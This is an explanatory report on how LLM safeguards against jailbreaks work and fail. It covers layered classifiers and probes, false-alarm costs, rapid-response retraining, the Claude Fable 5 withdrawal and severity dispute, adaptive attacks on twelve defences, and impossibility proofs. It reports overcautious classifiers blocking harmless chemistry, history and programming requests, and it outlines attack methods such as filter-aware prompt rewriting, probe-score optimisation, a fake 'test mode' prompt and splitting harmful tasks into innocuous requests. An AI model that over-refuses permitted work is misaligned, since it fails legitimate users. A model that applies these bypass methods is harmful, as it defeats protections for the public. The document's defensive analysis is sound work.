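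Yang's test did not involve jailbreaks, and no attacker adapted to the filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed used attack programs that had information about which defence was in place. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B. Wherever the measurements were precise enough to tell, multiplying the safeguards' individual miss rates underestimated the share of attacks that got past all seven. One safeguard, a classifier, cut attack success from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six made no clear difference. Against a second kind of attack, the same classifier let 19% through.

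The researchers couldn't determine how much of the overlap came from similarities between the safeguards, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered whichever safeguard is in place.

Each classifier Anthropic added stopped more attacks when Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their testers' prompts. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against trained refusals alone, 2% with an input classifier, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the other layers. The testers had written these prompts to beat the prototype, which already had both classifiers.

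Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and external classifier were more independent of each other than those of two external classifiers, and that combining the probe and classifier worked better than using either alone. Anthropic adds that a model's internal values are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results cast some doubt on this. One of their probes was good at telling ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones but blocked none of the attack prompts. The attack program could calculate the probe's score, and it changed the prompt until the score looked harmless.

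Their probe was simpler than Anthropic's, but the attacker's access also matters. Vicuna is an open model, so anyone with the weights and the probe can compute the score. Claude's users can't see the score from Anthropic's probe or the internal values it is computed from. Keeping the weights secret makes a probe harder to attack, just as it hinders a GCG search.

Similar language models used as filters seem to fail together much more often than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Mixing different kinds of filter brings a service closer to the 0.1% in the example, at least against attackers who don't adapt. An adaptive attacker searches for the few inputs that pass every filter, so the average rate at which the filters fail together on a fixed set of attacks can't predict how often that search will succeed.

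### Testing the whole pipeline

Many jailbreak studies test attacks on models that have no external filters. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests ten published attacks on five open and two closed models, with filters on both the prompt and the answer. It argues that an attack should count as a success only if it passes both filters and produces a harmful answer.

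The filters stopped many attacks that worked on the model alone. One attack, TAP, uses a language model to keep rewriting a prompt until it works. It succeeded on 98% of requests against the open model Mistral-7B. When Llama Guard was the filter, 8% of these attempts got past both checks, compared with 1% when the filter was OpenAI's o3 model.

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack they tried can be detected by at least one filter. This result is weaker than it sounds because one of the six filters, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless prompt. The table gives the results for requests with no jailbreak.

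| Filter | Harmful requests caught (%) | Harmless requests flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77 | 5 |
| Llama Guard | 96 | 6 |
| PromptGuard | 100 | 100 |
| InjecGuard | 47 | 6 |
| GradSafe | 97 | 12 |
| o3 | 99 | 14 |

The attacks in the main experiment were not designed to beat these filters. In a smaller test, the researchers changed TAP so that it kept rewriting the prompt until the answer also passed OpenAI's moderation service. Its success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter. The average number of rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4.

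Xin and colleagues take this as evidence that filters make jailbreaking require more effort. But the added effort was small, and attackers who put it in saw their success rate fall by less than ten percentage points. The test covered only one filter and one small model, so a stronger classifier might be much harder to get past.

Automated attacks can also beat stronger classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports an attack that beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, using only feedback on whether the service had blocked each input. But the attack needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and about 800,000 against OpenAI's. A great many of those queries were flagged, and the accounts used were exempt from bans.

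### The cost of false alarms

Any classifier can stop every attack by blocking everything, as PromptGuard nearly did. Developers have to choose a threshold, and a stricter one catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

Even a classifier with a very low false-alarm rate can block more harmless requests than attacks, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 seek help with weapons, and its classifier blocks 95 of those. If it also blocks 0.05% of the harmless requests, that is about 500 a day, or about five for every attack it catches. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would block about 50,000 harmless requests a day.

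Xin and colleagues measured the 5% in the table for OpenAI's service on harmless requests deliberately chosen to cover the same subjects as the harmful ones, so it isn't the share of ordinary traffic that the service blocks. The filters wrongly flagged a request for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology and another for a poem about the Holocaust. A filter that makes few mistakes overall can still be a serious nuisance to historians or chemists. Sharma and colleagues saw a larger rise in refusals for chemistry questions than for ordinary conversations. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

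Adding filters can cause more harmless requests to be blocked. If any one of three filters can block a request, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests independently, together they block about 3% of them. Independent filters catch more attacks together, but their false alarms also add up. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from measurements of each safeguard that their seven safeguards together would refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but the combined safeguards refused 83%.

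Anthropic's two-stage design avoids some of this because a flag from the probe alone doesn't block anything. But an attack the probe misses never reaches the stronger classifier, so the probe has to be sensitive enough to pass on almost every attack, even though most of what it passes on will be harmless.

False alarms also make it harder to find attackers. In the 0.05% example, more than four out of five blocked requests are harmless, so a provider that closed an account after one block would mostly punish innocent users. Providers therefore have to look for repeated flags or other signs of misuse.

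### The same classifier around an open model

Casper and colleagues point out that the user of a downloaded model can easily switch off a classifier published with it. The classifier only produces a score, so other software has to send it the text, read the score and stop the answer. The user controls that software, and the model works just as well without the classifier.

Someone running the network can also skip a probe by not calculating its score, even though the probe reads the model's internal values. They can remove a classifier without prefilling an answer or changing the weights, one of which is needed to remove trained refusals.

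A company that hosts an open model runs both the model and the classifier on its own servers. Its customers only send and receive text, as they would with a closed model, so they can't skip the check. Most of the models that Xin and colleagues tested with filters were open, and the filters stopped attacks on them too. A host can also use a probe, since it has the weights.

A host that leaves its classifier on can give an open model much of the protection that a closed model gets from its developer. A blocked customer can still take the request to another copy of the model. But if other hosts use filters too, the customer would have to run their own copy, which is hard for someone who can't afford the hardware for a large model.

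When a host relies on a publicly available classifier, attackers can download it along with the model and practise against both in private. Anthropic's customers can test its classifiers only by sending requests to Anthropic, which can record each attempt.

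## What a provider can do after a jailbreak is found

Every filter described so far lets some attacks through, so a provider also needs a way to respond to them. The provider of a closed model can change its classifiers, retrain the model, close accounts or take the model offline, and these changes apply to every user. The developer of an open model can do the same only on its own servers.

### Learning of a jailbreak

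Providers learn of some jailbreaks from outside researchers, and several companies invite or pay for their reports. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set up a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model. It also announced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

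Providers find other jailbreaks in their own records. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says it keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks, although some customers dislike the policy. Once the company knows about a technique, it can search these records for other people who used it, but it may miss anyone who last used it more than 30 days earlier.

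Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rapid Response* that monitoring works best if most people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use much the same methods as attackers. An attacker with an unusual method has good reason to keep it secret. If the attacker's conversations also look like ordinary work, the provider may never notice the misuse, so it can't infer from a low number of known jailbreaks how many people are using unknown ones.

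### Retraining from a few examples

A provider can train its classifier to block a reported prompt. But the classifier learns little about other wordings from a single example, and the attacker can easily reword the prompt. To get more out of each example, Peng and colleagues tested a method they called rapid response.

The provider first collects one or a few successful attacks. A language model then writes many imitations of each, using the same technique to make different harmful requests. The provider trains its filter on the originals, the imitations and a set of harmless prompts. In the experiment, the researchers generated 1,000 imitations for each technique. The model that wrote them had safety training, so the researchers prefilled its answers to prevent refusals.

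Researchers compared five defences that a provider can update after seeing examples of a jailbreak. They tested six jailbreak techniques on GPT-4o and two small open models, each with a classifier called Llama Guard 2 checking the prompts. Fine-tuning the classifier worked best. After it was trained on one example of each technique, the success rate of new attacks using the same techniques fell by 99.6%. For variants the classifier had not seen, such as prompts with an extra layer of disguise, the rate fell by 93.6%.

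The imitations accounted for much of the improvement. When the researchers fine-tuned the classifier on the original examples alone, the average success rate over both kinds of attack was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with all the imitations.

In another defence, a language model wrote text patterns for the filter to search for. This cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but it worked much less well on variants. Because such a filter recognises particular wording, a provider that tests it only on reported attacks could mistake it for a complete fix.

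The classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts after fine-tuning than before. Peng and colleagues caution that the test may understate the increase, because its harmless prompts came from the same collection as those used in training.

These figures are from 2024 and describe a fixed set of attacks. Nobody studied the repaired filter to find a way round it, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge an attacker might do. Even without studying the filter, an attacker who tried eleven new variants would succeed about half the time if each had a 6.4% chance of working, independently of the others.

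Rapid response also lets some attacks succeed before the provider repairs the filter. Peng and colleagues assumed in their experiment that the provider could recognise a harmful answer only after sending it. They therefore consider the method inadequate on its own where a single answer could cause great harm. It is more useful where an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the provider may repair the filter before the series is complete. Sharma and colleagues believe an untrained person would need such a series to make a chemical or biological weapon.

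A provider can also retrain a classifier to be more lenient. After releasing Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the model's biology classifier and retrained the classifier to allow more harmless research. The company could correct its excessive caution without changing the model.

### Closing accounts

Closing an attacker's account stops that person without making the filters stricter for everyone else. But the attacker keeps any answers they already have, and may open another account under a different name. Closing accounts is more useful against attacks that take many attempts.

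Suppose each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, and the provider notices every failure and closes an account after 20 of them. Each account then gives the attacker about a 2% chance of success, so the attacker would need around 50 accounts on average. If each attempt had a one in ten chance, the attacker would succeed before the ban 88% of the time.

Account bans are most useful to a provider whose filters are already strong. An ordinary customer who repeated the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers would have to hide about 660,000 queries or spread them over many accounts. But someone who copies a working universal jailbreak from a website may need only one attempt, which might not trigger any alarm.

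### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A provider can also take the whole model offline. Anthropic did this in June 2026, after the US government restricted access to two of its models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to keep users from the most dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

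Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It is unclear why Amazon was testing the model, but *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

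According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said that government officials called at 1 p.m. the next day, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. An administration official told Axios that they had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. US rules count giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, according to the law firm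 Steptoe. The order therefore also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic complied with the letter in less than five hours, and no customer had a copy of the weights to run instead. Harmless users lost access too. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5, Nolan reports. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Export-control lawyers also doubted that the order was legal, because customers use these models remotely and the regulations don't cover remote access.

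Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. When its classifiers block a request, the service now passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming, but doesn't say how much more often. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, not to reworded versions of it. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, variants were about sixteen times as likely as familiar attacks to still work after a repair. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)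 tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that, besides the classifier, the government got Anthropic to agree to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on releasing future models, and to disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back.

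### The dispute over severity

Anthropic and the government disagreed from the start about how much the bypass mattered. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes her account of the experiment. The researchers used some code with publicly known flaws and some in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the repairs into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

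A repair can help an attacker because it shows where the flaw was. Someone could have a model repair another company's software, compare the repaired version with the original, and attack copies that still have the flaw. But programmers ask for repairs all the time, and Moussouris argued that models have to give this kind of help for defenders to keep up.

Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same flaws when Anthropic tested them on the same material. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

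Anthropic also explained that it had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers should then get only harmless or ambiguous help, and Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as this kind of bypass. A provider with a wide margin should therefore expect many reports of minor bypasses, because its classifiers block more harmless requests that people can find ways to get through.

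Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes a post by David Sacks, a White House adviser, giving the government's side. He wrote that a trusted partner had broken through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that a bypass giving people the use of a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would not have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

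Reuters reports that Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Four members of Congress from both parties had already asked the department about its technical evaluations (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

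Anthropic judged the bypass by the answers the researchers got with it, while Sacks judged it by what the safeguard was meant to protect. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the answers in the report were nothing special, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have produced. A test on easy flaws can't show whether Fable 5 would have found difficult ones in the same way.

Thezvi, who thinks there was no real jailbreak, suggests an experiment that could settle the question. It would use real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos can find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 can't. One group would try to exploit the flaw by using the technique on Fable 5, and another would try with the weaker models. If the first group did no better, the technique would have given an attacker very little.

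Anthropic also objected to the precedent. It argued that every model has narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models because of them would stop nearly all new releases. This is a strong objection to automatic recall, but it is less persuasive against a short pause while a company investigates. Even thezvi thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down while it argued its case, if only for political reasons.

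### A scale for severity

After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale uses four criteria to rate jailbreaks from CJS-0, for findings that only need to be noted, to CJS-4, for critical ones.

| Criterion | What it measures | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Answers that match expert work or greatly speed up experts |
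| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task the technique works on | One technique that works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Success in one or two tries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A technique that is already public |

The four scores add up to an initial level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other three scores.

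Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover the flaw at that time would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The rating therefore has to change as other tools improve, even if the jailbroken model gives the same answer.

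The two sides' accounts of the Fable 5 jailbreak lead to different ratings on this scale. If other models could give all the help that the technique unlocked, as Anthropic maintains, the capability gain and the rating are both zero. If the technique opened the way to Mythos's special abilities, as Sacks believed, it would score high on the first criterion and, because it took only an ordinary request, probably on the third. The assessor still has to find out which account is true. Anthropic has a stake in the answer, because it proposed the scale soon after arguing that its own model's jailbreak was minor.

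One reason the draft gives for raising a jailbreak's rating is that the company can't fix it soon. Anthropic promises to start countermeasures against the most severe class of jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using to cripple power grids or banks, as soon as it confirms the severity. By the draft's reasoning about repair, a dangerous jailbreak of an open model should rate higher than the same jailbreak of a closed one, because the developer can't apply countermeasures to copies people have downloaded.

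### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer can't update it, read its conversations or switch it off. Makers of ordinary software can still repair much of what runs on other people's computers, because users install security updates to protect themselves. But a person running an open model may want to exploit a jailbreak rather than fix it. A corrected open model is still useful to a company that runs a chatbot and doesn't want its customers to jailbreak it.

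A developer can repair every copy of an open model only before publishing the weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint evaluation of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights. The safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or from attacking a simulated company network. Moonshot could still have delayed the release and strengthened the refusals for everyone.

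Kimi K3 was also much less capable than the best closed models. In one test, the institutes gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The leading US models gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The institutes had turned off the US models' external safeguards, so these figures compare what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

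The network had no active defenders, and the institutes conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to them. Weak refusals in such a model can still lead to lasting harm. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the UK institute's warning that open models' growing cyber abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

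The universal jailbreak that FAR.AI found in the later Kimi K3.1 Pro will likewise work on existing copies for as long as people have them. Those copies may become less useful for cyberattacks, as in the Log4Shell example, because defenders repair the flaws that an old model can find, but correct instructions for making a poison don't go out of date.

This also affects what researchers do with their findings. Struppek and colleagues explain that FAR.AI tells developers about weaknesses they can patch and shares the others with the wider community. Telling only the developer would not protect anyone from existing copies of the model, but a wider warning may help companies that use it add their own filters.

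### Open models on a company's servers

A company that hosts an open model can take most of the steps that Anthropic took. It can keep records, close accounts, put a retrained classifier in front of the model, replace the model with a corrected version or stop offering it.

DeepSeek had these powers over its own service, but FAR.AI found that an old jailbreak from social media, written for DeepSeek-V3.2, still worked there on DeepSeek-V4-Pro without changes. The prompt was written as if the developer had put the model into a test mode without restrictions.

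The open weights don't explain this failure, because DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro to refuse the known jailbreak before release and could have blocked the prompt on its own servers afterwards. Either it tried neither or its attempts didn't work. A closed model would be just as exposed if its provider ignored a public jailbreak, so the ability to fix a closed model after release makes it more secure only if the provider uses it.

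DeepSeek can block the prompt on its own service. But every other host of its model would have to learn of the jailbreak and act on it separately, and an attacker needs to find only one that hasn't.

Several companies may host a closed model too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Fable 5 through their cloud services, but under agreements with Anthropic. When Anthropic withdrew the model, customers couldn't get it from any of them.

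## Arguments that jailbreaks cannot be patched

Developers can usually block a jailbreak once they know about it, so people who call jailbreaks unpatchable tend to mean that nobody will ever block them all. When Zou and colleagues published their suffixes in 2023, they wrote that it was unclear whether developers could "ever" fully patch the weakness, a remark Willison (2023) highlighted on his blog. In *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier went further and predicted that nobody would ever fully secure language models against this kind of attack. Some evidence supports this view, as do several mathematical proofs, though the proofs cover less than their titles suggest.

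### The precedent of image recognition

In 2013 researchers found that they could make an image-recognition program mislabel a picture by changing the picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Others spent the next decade trying to prevent this. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), variants of simple, known attacks regularly defeated even defences published at leading conferences. Some researchers put a detector in front of the program to catch altered pictures, but attackers learned to fool the detector and the program at the same time.

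Developers have had some success with generating new attacks throughout training and teaching the model the right answer to each, but this mainly protects against the kinds of attack used in training. Zou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that companies almost never used the best defences for image recognition, because these defences needed too much computing power, made the model worse at labelling ordinary pictures and usually stopped only a narrow range of attacks.

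Zou and colleagues suspected that language models might follow the same pattern. They thought the precedent was a good reason to look for alternatives to repairing models after they have learned to produce harmful content.

However, language models are harder to attack than image models in some ways. An attacker can change every pixel of a picture slightly, using the gradient to choose the direction. Text changes by whole tokens, and a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect. A typical GCG search evaluates about 256,000 candidate prompts to build one short suffix. According to Nasr and colleagues, automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable than those on image models, and skilled people regularly do better.

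The attackers' goals also differ. Someone attacking an image program may be satisfied with any wrong label, while someone asking for help with a weapon needs a correct and detailed answer. But a jailbreaker can write anything, whereas an altered picture has to look unchanged. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) adds that progress was easier to measure with images because researchers could count wrong labels. With a chat model, it is often unclear what counts as a successful attack.

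Newer language models are also harder to jailbreak with known techniques. 0DIN, an organisation that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI systems, keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks and tries them on new models. It found that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure would probably have been higher if Anthropic had not withdrawn Fable 5 during testing. These numbers show that Anthropic is getting better at blocking techniques that others have reported, but not how many remain undiscovered.

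The history of image recognition is therefore a good reason to doubt that a complete defence is close. It is weaker evidence that one is impossible, because it consists of failed attempts on a somewhat different problem.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Defences for language models also have a poor record. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. The defences' developers had mostly tested them against fixed lists of old attacks or automated attacks not adjusted to the defence, and most had reported attack success rates near zero.

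The automated attacks all worked in a loop. A program proposed prompts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the most promising ones to propose better ones. One version used gradients. In another, a language model wrote the prompts and received further training whenever they scored well. A third kept a pool of prompts and had a language model vary the best of them. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

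For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work. The table gives their best automated results.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after any untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety instruction found by automated search | 98% |
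| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Check text with a separate classifier | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Checks text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Sets a hidden test task and checks whether the text disrupts it | 100% |
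| MELON | Runs an AI agent twice, once on a dummy task, and compares its actions | 95% |

Testing a defense against a fixed set of attacks can overstate its security. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of a standard set of attacks but 96% of adaptive ones. MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing about its dummy task. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when developed without that knowledge and 95% of the time when developed with it.

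On a selected group of defences and tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants in the competition together succeeded in all of them.

If one in five published defences could withstand attacks like these, there would be only about a 7% chance that a random sample of twelve included none of them. The researchers did not choose their twelve at random, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that strong defences are rare among published ones.

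The study is less direct evidence about jailbreaks than it appears from its numbers, because only two of the defences it tested, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were mainly meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers. Both failed almost completely. The other defences dealt mostly with prompt injection through hidden instructions.

The attackers also had advantages that a customer of a closed model lacks. When they attacked the classifiers, their program could use each classifier's confidence score to improve the next prompt. They also assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, which is the usual standard in computer security, and did not try to measure how hard it was to break.

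Nasr and colleagues argued that researchers should test defences much harder before making claims about them, and that surviving even a hard test does not prove a defence secure. They did not conclude that good defences are impossible, and they thought classifiers were still worth using because they stop less sophisticated attackers.

### Why a small chance of bad behaviour may be enough

Failed defences leave open the possibility that someone will invent a better one. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that no amount of ordinary safety training will be enough. They describe a trained model as a mixture of two text generators, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

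P = *α*P₋ + (1 − *α*)P₊

Here P₋ is the bad generator, P₊ is the good one, and *α* is the weight of the bad one before the user types anything. The idea is that a model learns from many kinds of text, some polite and some vicious, and keeps traces of all of them. Safety training makes *α* small.

A prompt changes the weights. If the bad generator would be much more likely than the good one to write a certain prompt, then the prompt is evidence that the text comes from the bad generator, and the model continues it accordingly. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the bad generator after a prompt *s* is

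*α*P₋(*s*) / (*α*P₋(*s*) + (1 − *α*)P₊(*s*))

Suppose *α* is 0.001, meaning the model behaves badly one time in a thousand, and the attacker writes sentences that are each ten times more likely under the bad generator.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of bad to good | Weight of the bad generator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10 to 999 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 100 to 999 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 999 | 50.0% |
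| 4 | 10,000 to 999 | 90.9% |
| 5 | 100,000 to 999 | 99.0% |

More safety training helps little in this example. If it reduces *α* by a factor of ten, the attacker needs only one more sentence.

The theorem itself rests on three assumptions. The weight *α* must be above zero. The bad generator must stay bad whatever the prompt. Finally, text written by the bad generator must keep telling the two apart, so that each sentence adds on average at least *β* to the logarithm of the odds. In the example *β* is about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and call *γ* a negative score that the bad generator's average never exceeds. They prove that some prompt with a length of

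(1/*β*) × (log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4)

sentences brings the model's average score below *γ* + *ε*, however small *ε* is. With the numbers above and an *ε* of 0.1, the formula gives 4.6, so five sentences are enough.

The result also covers some common precautions. If the developer puts its own instructions before the user's prompt, the attacker needs more sentences, roughly in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the developer generates 1,000 replies and sends only the best-behaved one, the attacker in the example needs three more sentences. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good generator, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them.

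Wolf and colleagues tried this on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with safety training. They couldn't separate the model into two generators, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used it to write the prompts. After about three sentences, the original model began to behave like the copy. They saw similar results for hostility to immigration. Neither behaviour is much like giving instructions for a weapon, which also have to be correct.

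The weakest assumption is probably that each further sentence adds evidence. If a developer trains a model to refuse after typical attack prompts, those prompts are no longer a sign of the bad generator, because the good one has learned from such text too. The theorem still holds if the evidence per sentence shrinks slowly enough, but the experiments did not show whether it shrinks that slowly with dangerous requests.

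The proof also covers only a model on its own, and only the next sentence it writes. The prompts work because they are text that a badly behaved model is far more likely to write than a well-behaved one. Such text tends to look bad, so a classifier in front of the model could look for it. Attackers may find prompts that look harmless, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that such prompts exist. Prompts also can't draw out facts that the model never learned.

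Even so, the theorem explains why a low rate of harmful answers in ordinary use is poor evidence of security. A model that misbehaves once in a million ordinary conversations may still do so reliably after a few well-chosen sentences. Safety training makes bad behaviour rarer, but Wolf and colleagues found hints that it might also make such behaviour easier to bring out, because it increased the difference between the two generators.

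### What a filter cannot recognise

That theorem leaves out external classifiers, but two groups have tried to prove that no classifier, however good, can solve the problem.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible computer program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. Many models write programs, so no filter can always tell whether a program they write is malicious.

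This is true but has limited practical importance. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, while real computers and answers are finite. A filter also doesn't have to judge every possible program. It can block any it can't analyse, but this would annoy some programmers. Antivirus software faces the same theoretical limit and is still useful, although virus writers keep finding ways to evade it.

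They next argue that a filter that reads only the model's answers must either allow everything or forbid everything, because users can ask for answers in code. Suppose the filter allows cake recipes and forbids bomb recipes. Some code turns a particular bomb recipe into a particular cake recipe. A user who knows the code could ask the model to apply it, then decode the cake recipe. To be consistent, the filter would have to forbid that cake recipe too, and the same reasoning applies to every text.

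The proof assumes that the model can apply without error any code the user describes. It also leaves out the difficulty of finding a useful code. To build one that turns a bomb recipe into that cake recipe, the user would already need the bomb recipe. Ordinary encryption doesn't require the user to know the answer, but it produces gibberish, which a filter can block. The proof also covers only filters that check just the answer. Anthropic's newer classifier checks the question too, so it can detect a request to use a code.

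Glukhov and colleagues' most practical argument is that people can build harmful things from harmless parts. Someone who knows how ransomware works could ask a model for each component in a separate conversation, as an ordinary programming task, and then combine them. A filter that checks each conversation separately has no basis for blocking any of them.

In an extreme version, a service allows only two different answers. The user tells the model to use one for 0 and the other for 1, then extracts a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight digits each, would take 24,000 requests. This would work only if the model made almost no mistakes and nothing checked the user's instructions. The provider would also have a good chance of noticing so many strange requests from one account.

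Attackers who split a harmful task into harmless requests are hard to stop completely because each request is harmless on its own. But the attacker must know what to ask for and how to combine the answers, which may be the hard part of building a complicated weapon. The method is more useful to a competent programmer who wants to save time than to a beginner. Monitoring that compares a customer's conversations over days or weeks could also catch some of these attacks. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with measures such as monitoring users and restricting access, instead of waiting for a perfect classifier.

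A classifier normally has to use much less computing power than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit this difference with a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle, a kind of coded message that is quick to write but takes a long calculation to read.

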